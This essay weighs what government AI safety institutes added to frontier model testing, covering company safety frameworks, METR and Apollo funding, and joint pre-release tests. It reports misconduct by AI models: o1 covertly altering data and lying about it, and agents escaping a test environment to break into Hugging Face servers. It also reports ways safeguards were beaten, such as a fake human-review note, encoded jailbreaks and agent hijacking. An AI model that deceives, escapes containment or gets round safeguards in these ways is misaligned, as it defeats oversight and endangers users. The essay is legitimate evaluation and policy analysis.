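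Developers made some of the relevant decisions even earlier. In March 2023, before the British government set up its taskforce, Anthropic announced that it planned to make public commitments of this kind and to let an outside organisation evaluate its models. Before releasing GPT-4 that month, OpenAI had outside experts test whether it could help with weapons or hacking, or replicate itself. OpenAI (2023) also described a joint board with Microsoft that had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. GPT-4 was the first model the board reviewed.

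These policies give test results commercial consequences. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), under OpenAI's original framework the company rated each type of risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the final rating was medium or below, so it needed test results before it could sell one. It also had to stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists six releases for which the company had published its findings by the time it revised the framework: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5.

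Companies also have ordinary business reasons to test. When Anthropic (2023) announced its policy, it compared it to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling a product, which ultimately benefits customers. It hoped that rivals would compete to solve safety problems, because a developer that had to pause until its safeguards were ready would want to finish them quickly. Public rankings add pressure. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) put OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and its work with a range of outside testers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, cite research suggesting that companies often respond to such assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators, though a company that wants good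 relations with regulators is partly responding to the state.

On this evidence, at least Anthropic and OpenAI would have tested their models for dangerous capabilities even if there had been no government institutes. It is less clear whether their tests would have been as good, or whether other companies would have followed.

### What ministers asked for

In September 2023 the British Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. The request covered nine areas, including model evaluations and "responsible capability scaling", the government's term for what a scaling policy does. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published theirs on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government later listed a seventh company,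 Inflection.

Anthropic published its policy in the same month as Donelan's request. The policy ran to more than 20 pages and had formal board approval, so it is unlikely to have started with the minister's letter. But even this policy, the earliest, was not wholly independent of governments. Besides crediting ARC Evals, Anthropic wrote that its commitments were in the spirit of emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US, and that its level 2 measures overlapped substantially with promises that it and other companies had made to the White House in July.

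OpenAI's case is more mixed. It announced in its reply to the British request that it was developing a Preparedness Framework, which it published less than eight weeks later. The summit may have brought the announcement forward, but it was probably not the reason for the project, since OpenAI was already setting up a team to run it and was drawing on lessons from reviewing GPT-4.

The other companies, Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft, answered Donelan's request in 2023 with documents but no scaling policies. None of them is among the three companies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists as having a detailed policy before the Seoul summit in May 2024. The replies did at least let outsiders compare companies. In the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, 15 researchers and regulation experts scored six companies against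 42 practices that the government had recommended and found that none met more than 82% of them.

The Seoul summit had a stronger effect because it set a deadline. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, if they had not already, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed them to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds, and consider results from outside evaluators and their home governments. Four more companies joined later.

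Three of the original 16 signatories had a detailed policy before Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that 12 companies, all signatories, had one by March 2025. The nine newcomers were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. The growth then stopped, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written after Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, still counts 12. It would be odd for the growth to stop just after the deadline if the idea had simply been spreading from company to company.

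Not all signatories published the framework they had promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six without one: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung published something different.

Nobody can know which of the nine would have written a policy without Seoul, but Cohere, G42, Naver and Nvidia probably would not have. They faced less public pressure over catastrophic risk than the leading laboratories, and Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks put more weight on risks in particular uses of AI. Naver is based in South Korea, whose government co-hosted the summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had not written a policy in the seven months after Bletchley, so they probably would not have done so by February 2025, though customers or lawmakers would have pushed them towards it later. Magic, a start-up building coding models, seems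 more likely to have been following METR's idea, because its policy covers autonomous replication, METR's original subject. It is unclear whether xAI would have written a policy.

Companies' own reports can make a summit look more influential than it was. OpenAI published its safety framework in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) presented that framework as progress on commitments that included those made at Seoul. At the summit, OpenAI had described the commitments as in line with steps it had already taken. Companies also influenced governments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke about the company's policy at Bletchley, and Anthropic wrote in its *Policy Recap Q4 2023* that it hoped the policy would guide other developers and serve as a prototype for regulation.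 The Seoul summit then asked other companies to do something similar.

The testing institute contributed less to this than the government did. A minister can write to companies, and two governments can hold a summit, without employing anyone who can test a model. Ilott and Leung did write that "we secured commitments from 16 AI companies", but AISI's clearest separate contribution came afterwards, when it brought together experts from the signatory companies as they worked towards the deadline (AI Security Institute, *Conference on Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). That may have improved the policies, but the deadline already existed.

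### What the policies make companies test

A policy leads to testing only if it contains the right provisions. METR's December 2025 comparison shows which of the 12 policies set capability thresholds, which specify when or how often to test, and which commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities. Separating the policies by date suggests that the Seoul summit had less effect than the rise from 3 policies to 12 implies.

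| Element of the policy | Three companies with policies before Seoul | Nine companies that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 3 | 6 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 3 | 6 |
| Drawing out full abilities | 3 | 4 |
| All three elements | 3 | 4 |

The four newcomers with all three elements are Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft. So Seoul added at most four policies that, on paper, work like the original three.

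Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, examined the wording of the 12 policies more closely, scoring them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. They calculated that a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the part closest to testing. The 39% score suggests that the policies had created demand for evaluation methods faster than companies could work out what those methods should be.

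Vague wording is part of the reason. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. Several judged their risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. Precise numbers are not always better, though. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmark scores, which are easy to check but may be weak evidence of whether a model could help someone cause real harm. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because it considered methods for assessing these risks still immature.

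Outside checks were weaker still. Seven of the 12 policies scored zero for involving internal auditors, let alone external ones. In the same month as METR's comparison, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a persistent gap between what companies had published and what they did, and listed independent oversight among the basic requirements they failed to meet. Stelling and colleagues scored documents against practices that other industries took decades to develop, so low scores are unsurprising. A company may also test more than its policy requires, though outsiders can't easily tell whether it does.

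Anthropic's record shows how a company behaves when it polices itself. In a review of its first year under its safety policy, the company disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic (2026) keeps these admissions on its public page of updates, which is more than most companies offer. The company also responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work, a change that may have been sensible but that nobody outside the company had to approve.

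The same is true of the larger promises. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy to separate what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. The revision also created new demand for evidence by requiring public risk reports every three to six months. External experts must review these reports in some circumstances, though Anthropic said in February that its current models did not yet require such a review. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July keeps the risk reports and the rules for external review.

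The policies would also have left out some of what AISI did. Most of them cover biological weapons and hacking, and half cover AI that speeds up AI research. By December 2025 only Google DeepMind and Nvidia listed manipulation or persuasion among their risks, so the policies would not have produced a persuasion experiment with 76,000 people. They also give a company no reason to attack its competitors' safeguards and compare the results with its own. They would most likely have led companies to test their own models for help with weapons and hacking.

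### Laws that create the same demand

Legislators have since made some of these promises compulsory. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. It allows fines of up to $1 million for companies that violate their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. Companies can comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so there is always another tier to test for. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023, when it said it would define the tests for each safety level before training a model at the level below.

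New York and Illinois followed. New York's law, which also requires published frameworks, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Bommasani, Singer and colleagues had argued for third-party evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Auditors will need methods and trained staff, which they could get from METR or a private firm as well as from a government institute.

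OpenAI's response shows how law can change what a company assesses. In 2023 the company planned to track persuasion as a catastrophic risk. By December 2025 its voluntary policy tracked only biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Manipulation returned in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document OpenAI wrote to meet the Californian and European rules. However, OpenAI adds that monitoring a model after release may deal with manipulation better than testing it beforehand, so the rules may not have led to a new test.

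All of these laws can create demand without a testing institute, and California passed SB 53 without having one of its own. They also came too late to explain the 12 policies, because none of them required a framework as of March 2025. Some companies may have been preparing for them, particularly in Europe, where the AI Act had passed the year before. Seoul most likely led the largest companies to adopt frameworks about a year before SB 53 and the EU code would have required them. Its effect may last longer for smaller developers that the laws don't cover, but those companies do less frontier testing.

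However, GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. If Seoul made such frameworks look like normal practice, it also made those rules easier to write. But Anthropic's original policy helped in the same way, and OpenAI, in its document for regulators, credits METR with the idea for these frameworks.

### Dividing the credit

An estimate of the institutes' contribution depends on how far one treats the safety policies as the developers' own. As an invented example, suppose companies ran 100 tests under their policies between 2023 and 2026, with 90 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and 10 at the nine companies that followed. The percentages below are also invented.

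| Assumed share of tests due to governments | Early three | Later nine | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% at the early three, 70% at the later nine | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| 50% at the early three, 70% at the later nine | 45 | 7 | 52 |

The nine newcomers account for more policies than the early three, but they hardly affect the result. Crediting governments with all of the newcomers' tests instead of 70% would add only 3 tests. Raising governments' share of the early three's tests from 10% to a little over 13% would add the same number.

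The second row fits the evidence best. Governments had little influence on Anthropic's policy or its work with ARC Evals, and OpenAI was testing for dangerous capabilities before the taskforce existed. The main uncertainty is Google DeepMind, which published its framework eight months after Anthropic and in the same month as the Seoul summit. Either a rival's example or the approaching summit could explain the timing.

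The credit for those 16 tests goes to governments in general, so AISI can claim only part of it. If AISI deserves a quarter, for its expertise and its conference, its share is 4 tests. Counting these as work induced elsewhere would raise the invented institute's net contribution after two years from 9 evaluations to 13. If developers would also have done less without government pressure, perhaps only 10 of the institute's own 20 evaluations would have happened anyway, instead of 12, which brings the total to 15. Treating the policies as partly the work of the state therefore raises the estimate by two-thirds in this example, and 4 of the 6 added evaluations are tests the institute never ran.

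## How far would METR, Apollo Research and universities have got alone?

Developers' safety policies mostly lead them to test their own models. Outside testing began separately, in non-profits and universities, and some of it started before any government institute existed.

### Outside testing before the institutes

ARC Evals started as part of the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit. According to a copy of its early website kept by Longterm Wiki, it had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so this work came before the British taskforce. Under the group's plan, someone would check whether a large new system was capable of potentially catastrophic acts before its developer released it. If it was, the developer would have to give strong guarantees that the system would not carry them out. ARC Evals worked mainly on the checking,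 particularly for autonomous replication. It published its pilot method for testing agents in August 2023.

In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and co-authors from universities, non-profits and rival developers published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They proposed testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it tends to use them, and using the results to decide how to train, release and secure it. The Frontier AI Taskforce was hiring and consulting people who had already argued for this kind of testing. By the end of October, it had announced roles for four of the co-authors: Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano as advisers, Divya Siddarth on secondment, and Jade Leung, who had left OpenAI to join.

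Apollo Research (2023) announced its launch on 29 May. It planned to break deception down into its components and prerequisites, build tests for them, and audit the leading companies' models as an outside party. The taskforce was still being set up, so it probably did not shape this plan.

University researchers could often start without asking companies for anything because they could use openly available models, as the Carnegie Mellon team did to develop its jailbreaks.

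### Who paid

Apollo Research began with philanthropic money. At its launch, it estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, recommended by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a later grant of $2,178,700. Apollo's early appeal to donors, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, put the cost of one more researcher at $150,000 to $250,000, including computing. If that was the annual cost, the two grants would have paid for about 15 to 25 researchers for a year.

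On its first anniversary, Apollo Research (2024) reported that it had grown from 7 to 15 staff in about eight months. It had seven philanthropic funders and two commercial contracts, and AISI had hired it to build tests for deception. Some people still took jobs in industry because Apollo lacked the money to make offers quickly enough or match the pay. At the end of 2024, according to its *18-month update* (2024), Apollo had income from both governments and AI companies, but its leaders still spent a lot of time raising money that they could have spent on technical work.

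In January 2026 Apollo announced it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a non-profit. It had planned such a change since 2023, when it told donors it might turn to private investors if philanthropy fell short. Without government contracts, Apollo would probably have survived, but more of its money would have come from investors and the companies it tested.

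METR has relied on donations and refused money from AI companies. It received its first large institutional grant, from the Audacious Project, in October 2024, more than a year after it published its pilot study of agents. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) explains that METR would use the grant to test whether models can act as autonomous agents, while RAND focused on misuse. Philanthropists could therefore pay for a division of labour much like the one inside AISI.

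By 2026 METR also had government money. METR lists AISI among its funders and says that a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. The two organisations' finances now look quite different:

| Source of money | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Main source | Main source at first, now partial support |
| AI companies | No payments accepted | Paid contracts |
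| Governments | AISI funding, European AI Office contract | AISI contract |
| Private investors | None | Investment round announced in January 2026 |

Other evaluators have found customers too, among developers and non-profits as well as governments. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists projects the research group carried out for xAI, Anthropic, METR and the British science department. xAI paid for model evaluations in 2025, and METR paid for work on a software-engineering benchmark.

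Universities already paid researchers' salaries, but they had much less computing power than companies. The Frontier AI Taskforce called this a "compute divide" and helped to launch Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol with thousands of specialised chips. The shortage matters most for research that involves training models or examining their internal workings. A university group can test a public model with much less computing power.

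### How they got access

METR and Apollo mostly got access to unreleased models by agreement with each developer. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. By December of that year, it was also working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind and was starting partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

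These companies also give METR free tokens, which are credits for running their models. METR uses them for research as well as evaluations, so the companies support part of its work without paying it. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes, who leads METR, gives this free access as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. She also describes a policy of accepting some donations from AI companies' employees, but METR's current rules forbid donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

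University groups have mostly used public products and open-weight models, or have worked with a company, as Carnegie Mellon did with Anthropic in its research on network attacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessment was still like this in January 2026. When a developer shares private information, it usually does so under an individual contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can then influence the timing and scope of the test and what the evaluator publishes.

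### The taskforce's eleven partners

On 7 September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce announced partnerships with ARC Evals, Redwood Research, RAND, the security company Trail of Bits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for AI Safety. It then added Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific. On 30 October, it brought the total to eleven by adding Apollo and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for sharing access to data and models.

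The taskforce presented the partnerships as building on existing work. It introduced ARC Evals by describing the group's earlier tests for OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that the two teams would assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit. ARC Evals' work therefore predated the partnership, which recognised it and may have extended it.

Some of the other partnerships look more like new work, because the taskforce gave organisations with relevant skills particular tasks that they might not otherwise have taken on. Trail of Bits was beginning a study of the risks where cybersecurity and advanced AI meet. Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, were to join the taskforce to develop tests of models' social effects. OpenMined was to build infrastructure to help governments and research organisations study AI safety.

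RAND's case is less clear, because Christopher Mouton's team was among the taskforce's partners in September 2023, and Mouton, Lucas and Guest published their study of AI and biological attacks the following January. It is unclear from the dates whether the taskforce helped with the study. If it did, the study is weaker evidence that uplift research would have developed without government.

Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) presents the insider-trading experiment as a result of work on deception that Apollo had been doing since it began. Its anniversary report says that it developed the demonstration for the Bletchley summit. Both accounts can be true. Apollo would have studied deception anyway, but the summit gave it a deadline and an audience of ministers and company heads, and probably influenced its choice of insider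 trading, which is easy to explain to people outside the field.

In *Recommendations For The Next Stages Of The Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), published 19 days before the partnership was announced, Apollo Research asked the taskforce to coordinate evaluation efforts and to give grants and contracts to academics, non-profits and companies. It thought the taskforce should prioritise reviews that need state backing, such as those on national security or biosecurity. It wanted the taskforce to eventually become a regulator with the power to inspect and license developers.

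Apollo stood to gain from new grants, so its support for them is weak evidence that they were needed. Its advice on how to divide the work is more informative. Apollo argued that governments often lack the technical expertise to write AI standards and rely heavily on outsiders. It mainly wanted money, coordination and legal authority from the state, along with work on national security. It did not suggest that researchers needed the taskforce in order to invent tests for deception.

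### What was hard to do alone

No outside evaluator could insist on access, and METR had to make concessions to get it for its most ambitious project. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and shared private information about how they used them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company could withdraw without the public being told, at any point before it approved the use of its private information. The companies could also remove private details from the published report, and METR flagged these removals only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

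AISI could not insist on access either, but unlike ARC Evals, it was part of a government. The prime minister could ask company heads for access in person, and the government could propose a law if they refused.

Secret government information was a bigger obstacle. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for what companies tell METR. Only the researchers directly involved with an unreleased model know about it, and they use a codename. But however good its security, a private group can see a state's secrets only if the state decides to share them. The taskforce, by contrast, had the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, on its first advisory board.

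Classified knowledge may help an evaluator judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a biological weapon, but it adds little to METR's time-horizon measurements or Apollo's simulated insider-trading test. METR had chosen to study autonomy and Apollo deception, subjects they could largely study without classified knowledge.

Very large trials would have strained a small group's budget. If each of the 76,000 participants in AISI's persuasion experiment cost £5 (an invented figure), the total would be £380,000, or about $500,000. That is a third of Apollo's start-up grant but only about 3% of METR's grant from the Audacious Project, so METR could have paid for such a trial, though persuasion was not its subject. Laboratory studies also need specialised staff and premises. Anthropic has supported one, so government is not the only possible funder, but a company that pays for a study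 of its own product can also decide whether the study happens.

Independence is the least clear-cut problem. Apollo accepts payment from companies it evaluates, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out rules to limit the risk. Apollo refuses work if the payment depends on the result, and it accepts no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts, but a company that dislikes a result can still choose another evaluator next time. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of both METR and Apollo, call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

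METR avoids that problem by refusing payment, but it still depends on companies' goodwill. It stands by the conclusions of its 2026 risk report but acknowledges that this dependence affected the report. METR set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

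AISI's chief scientist has described a similar need to preserve relationships with developers. A publicly funded evaluator does not need a company's money, but under a voluntary system it still needs the company's permission to test unreleased models.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

METR's relationship with OpenAI became part of a public dispute in October 2026. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

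News broke on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation and that Balesni had also worked on it.

Korbak reported being told orally that the dismissal was over how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang was told the reason was having access to an executive's email. Wang said that OpenAI had granted this access for recruitment and that its IT staff had not acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

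OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

Outsiders cannot settle this from the public statements, because all sides have reputations to protect and OpenAI has not published the evidence needed to check its account. Even if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI may have objected to a real breach of confidentiality rather than to cooperation with METR itself. Korbak's case is also only one of three, and Wang reported a reason unrelated to METR.

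The episode could still affect outside testing. In a joint letter, the three researchers worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. They also feared that the dismissal would discourage colleagues from speaking up. It could do so even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who believe that talking to an evaluator is risky will share less. METR cannot protect its contacts inside a company, and AISI cannot do so directly, though a government could raise the matter with the company's leaders or investigate it under whistleblower laws.

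### Why they might have managed anyway

METR and Apollo kept getting access after the institutes arrived, and METR's became deeper. METR said the four companies in its 2026 pilot gave it more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had received in earlier projects. The companies could not veto the public report, whereas companies had been able to veto some of METR's previous work.

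In a separate project that spring, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. An Anthropic employee had proposed the collaboration. In June METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that it had carried out before the model's release. METR helped government as well as receiving help from it. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that at least one government unit was using Hawk, METR's software for running evaluations at large scale.

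This is strong evidence that companies will let private evaluators see unreleased systems, but weaker evidence about what would have happened without government institutes, because by 2026 developers were used to government testers and had promised at Seoul to consider outside evaluations, and AISI was helping to fund METR. The early tests of GPT-4 and Claude are better evidence because they happened before any of this.

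Outside evaluators were weaker on coverage. The LessWrong post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* criticised developers for making little use of them, though it missed one example, as its author later acknowledged. Google DeepMind had given outside groups several weeks with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn off its safety filters. Access of this kind depended on which companies agreed and when.

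In a note on its role, METR called developing evaluation science its top priority. It had not planned to test every new model itself. How much auditing it did would depend partly on its hiring, companies' willingness to give access, and whether governments preferred to do the work themselves. It also offered to help governments and other auditors run tests it had designed.

Without the institutes, METR and Apollo would probably still have developed their main methods at about the same time, since they published on replication, time horizons and deception before AISI did. But fewer models would have had outside testing. METR would have had to move researchers from developing new methods to routine testing. Apollo charges for its work, so it would have had more reason to take on this testing, but only for companies willing to pay.

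## What did government testing of unreleased models add?

ARC Evals had tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic before either institute existed. The institutes could still contribute by testing for dangers that METR and Apollo did not study, or by finding flaws that developers had missed.

### From agreement to system card

Neither institute can legally demand a model, so each needs the developer's agreement to test one before release. When the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, NIST said the institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, in close collaboration with its British partner.

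UK AISI prepares most of a test before it receives the model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes how staff write the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the report in advance, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make. AISI calls this preregistration, after the scientific practice of fixing a study's method before seeing the data. Preparing early leaves staff with less to decide when a release is close. They use code names for the company and the exercise, and only people on a named list can see the details.

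The developer then supplies a version of the model. The version matters because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can score badly on a biology test even if it has the knowledge. AISI therefore wanted a "helpful-only" version, which has not had this training, alongside the version meant for the public. It also wanted to switch off other safeguards and to fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks). In May 2026 NIST said that developers frequently gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

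Testers can learn more about a model when they have more time with it. Under AISI's 2024 plan, automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If the results were worrying, staff would spend another week or two drawing out the model's abilities by hand. Full red-teaming by experts, sometimes with an uplift study, could take several more weeks. A developer that allows only two weeks therefore leaves too little time for the most informative tests.

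US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe how they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Staff first ran the model on a practice set of tasks and read the records for faults that might hide its abilities. They corrected their prompts and software, then ran the full set. AISI asks companies not to log its tests so that its questions stay secret.

The institute reports privately to the developer, which decides whether to fix anything, delay the release or go ahead. The developer also decides what the system card includes. In the card for its o1 model, OpenAI (2024) wrote that both institutes had tested a version of o1 but that their evaluations were "not included in this report". The card did include a section each on Apollo's and METR's findings.

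### The joint tests of 2024

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first results in May 2024, on models that were already public. It found that even basic jailbreaks got past the models' safeguards. University researchers had shown the same for several commercial products in July 2023. In the same update, AISI said it had also tested a frontier model before release, but it gave no results.

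The first detailed public results from pre-release tests came from two joint exercises by the British and American institutes, one on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and one on o1, released that December. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with models already on the market. The scores below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

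| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best model compared | o1 | Best model compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking puzzles (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much. Each hacking puzzle is worth 2.5 percentage points, so Sonnet solved 13 and the best older model solved 14. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% on improving machine-learning models. A month later it was one of the models used for comparison with o1, but no comparison model scored above 49% on the same skill. Either the American institute left Sonnet out of that comparison, or a change in the set-up lowered its score by at least eight points. NIST's summary also gives o1's score on apprentice-level hacking tasks as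 36%, while the full report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46%.

The American institute relied heavily on public benchmarks, including Stanford's Cybench, which anyone with access to the models could have run. OpenAI had already tested o1 on more than a hundred hacking puzzles of its own and rated the model's cyber risk as low. The institutes' results gave little reason to doubt that rating, although they showed that o1 could solve three cryptography puzzles that no comparison model had solved.

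Some of the work was harder to replace. The American institute gave Sonnet software for analysing DNA and protein sequences, and the model then beat human experts on questions about those sequences. Without such tools, it had scored well below the experts on most of the biology questions, so testing it with questions alone would have understated its ability. Of AISI's 47 hacking challenges, 32 were private, which made it less likely that models had been trained on them. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of o1's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were.

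Apollo's tests of o1 gave the public information about deception, which the joint exercise did not cover. In one of Apollo's scenarios, the model covertly altered data in 19% of runs, and it nearly always lied when questioned about its actions. METR also tested o1 and found that it performed about as well on METR's tasks as people given two hours for each.

NIST mentions no change to either model as a result of the joint tests. Both institutes found that jailbreaks could usually or routinely defeat the version of Sonnet's safeguards they tested, which NIST noted was consistent with earlier research on other companies' models. The institutes also warned against reading their results as a judgement on whether a model was fit for release. In 2024, government testers mostly confirmed what developers and researchers already believed, which had some value as independent confirmation but added only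 modestly to the field.

### Flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed

The evidence that testing changed something is much better for 2025. On 12 September that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that the institutes had found in the companies' safeguards.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) explains that in May AISI began attacking the company's protections against biological misuse of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. AISI would break a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again. The two met about once a week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product or the way it enforced its rules, and others led it to retrain parts of its classifiers, the software that screens requests and answers.

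By the end, according to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its staff first thought other protections would stop an attacker from using them. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that an AI agent follows as though they came from its user. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Early access to the product helped CAISI understand its design, but CAISI apparently found the flaws after release,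 so continued testing contributed at least as much to this success as testing before launch.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes attacks on its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to detect and block jailbreaks. Testers got past early versions by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the exchange. They also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations to disguise them. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards to address the whole class of attack rather than that one example. Anthropic credits most of these findings to "government red-teamers", so outsiders can't tell which institute made which finding.

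Both companies were already looking for such flaws. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards, and Anthropic runs public bounty programmes that pay people for finding weaknesses. The institutes still found problems, which is good evidence that they added something. But the companies' own testers or outside bounty hunters might have found some of those problems later.

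The institutes' privileged access also makes the benefit harder to judge. OpenAI had suspended its system for banning accounts and let AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures would have been much harder for malicious users to find without such help. Fixing a flaw prevents less harm if few attackers could have found it.

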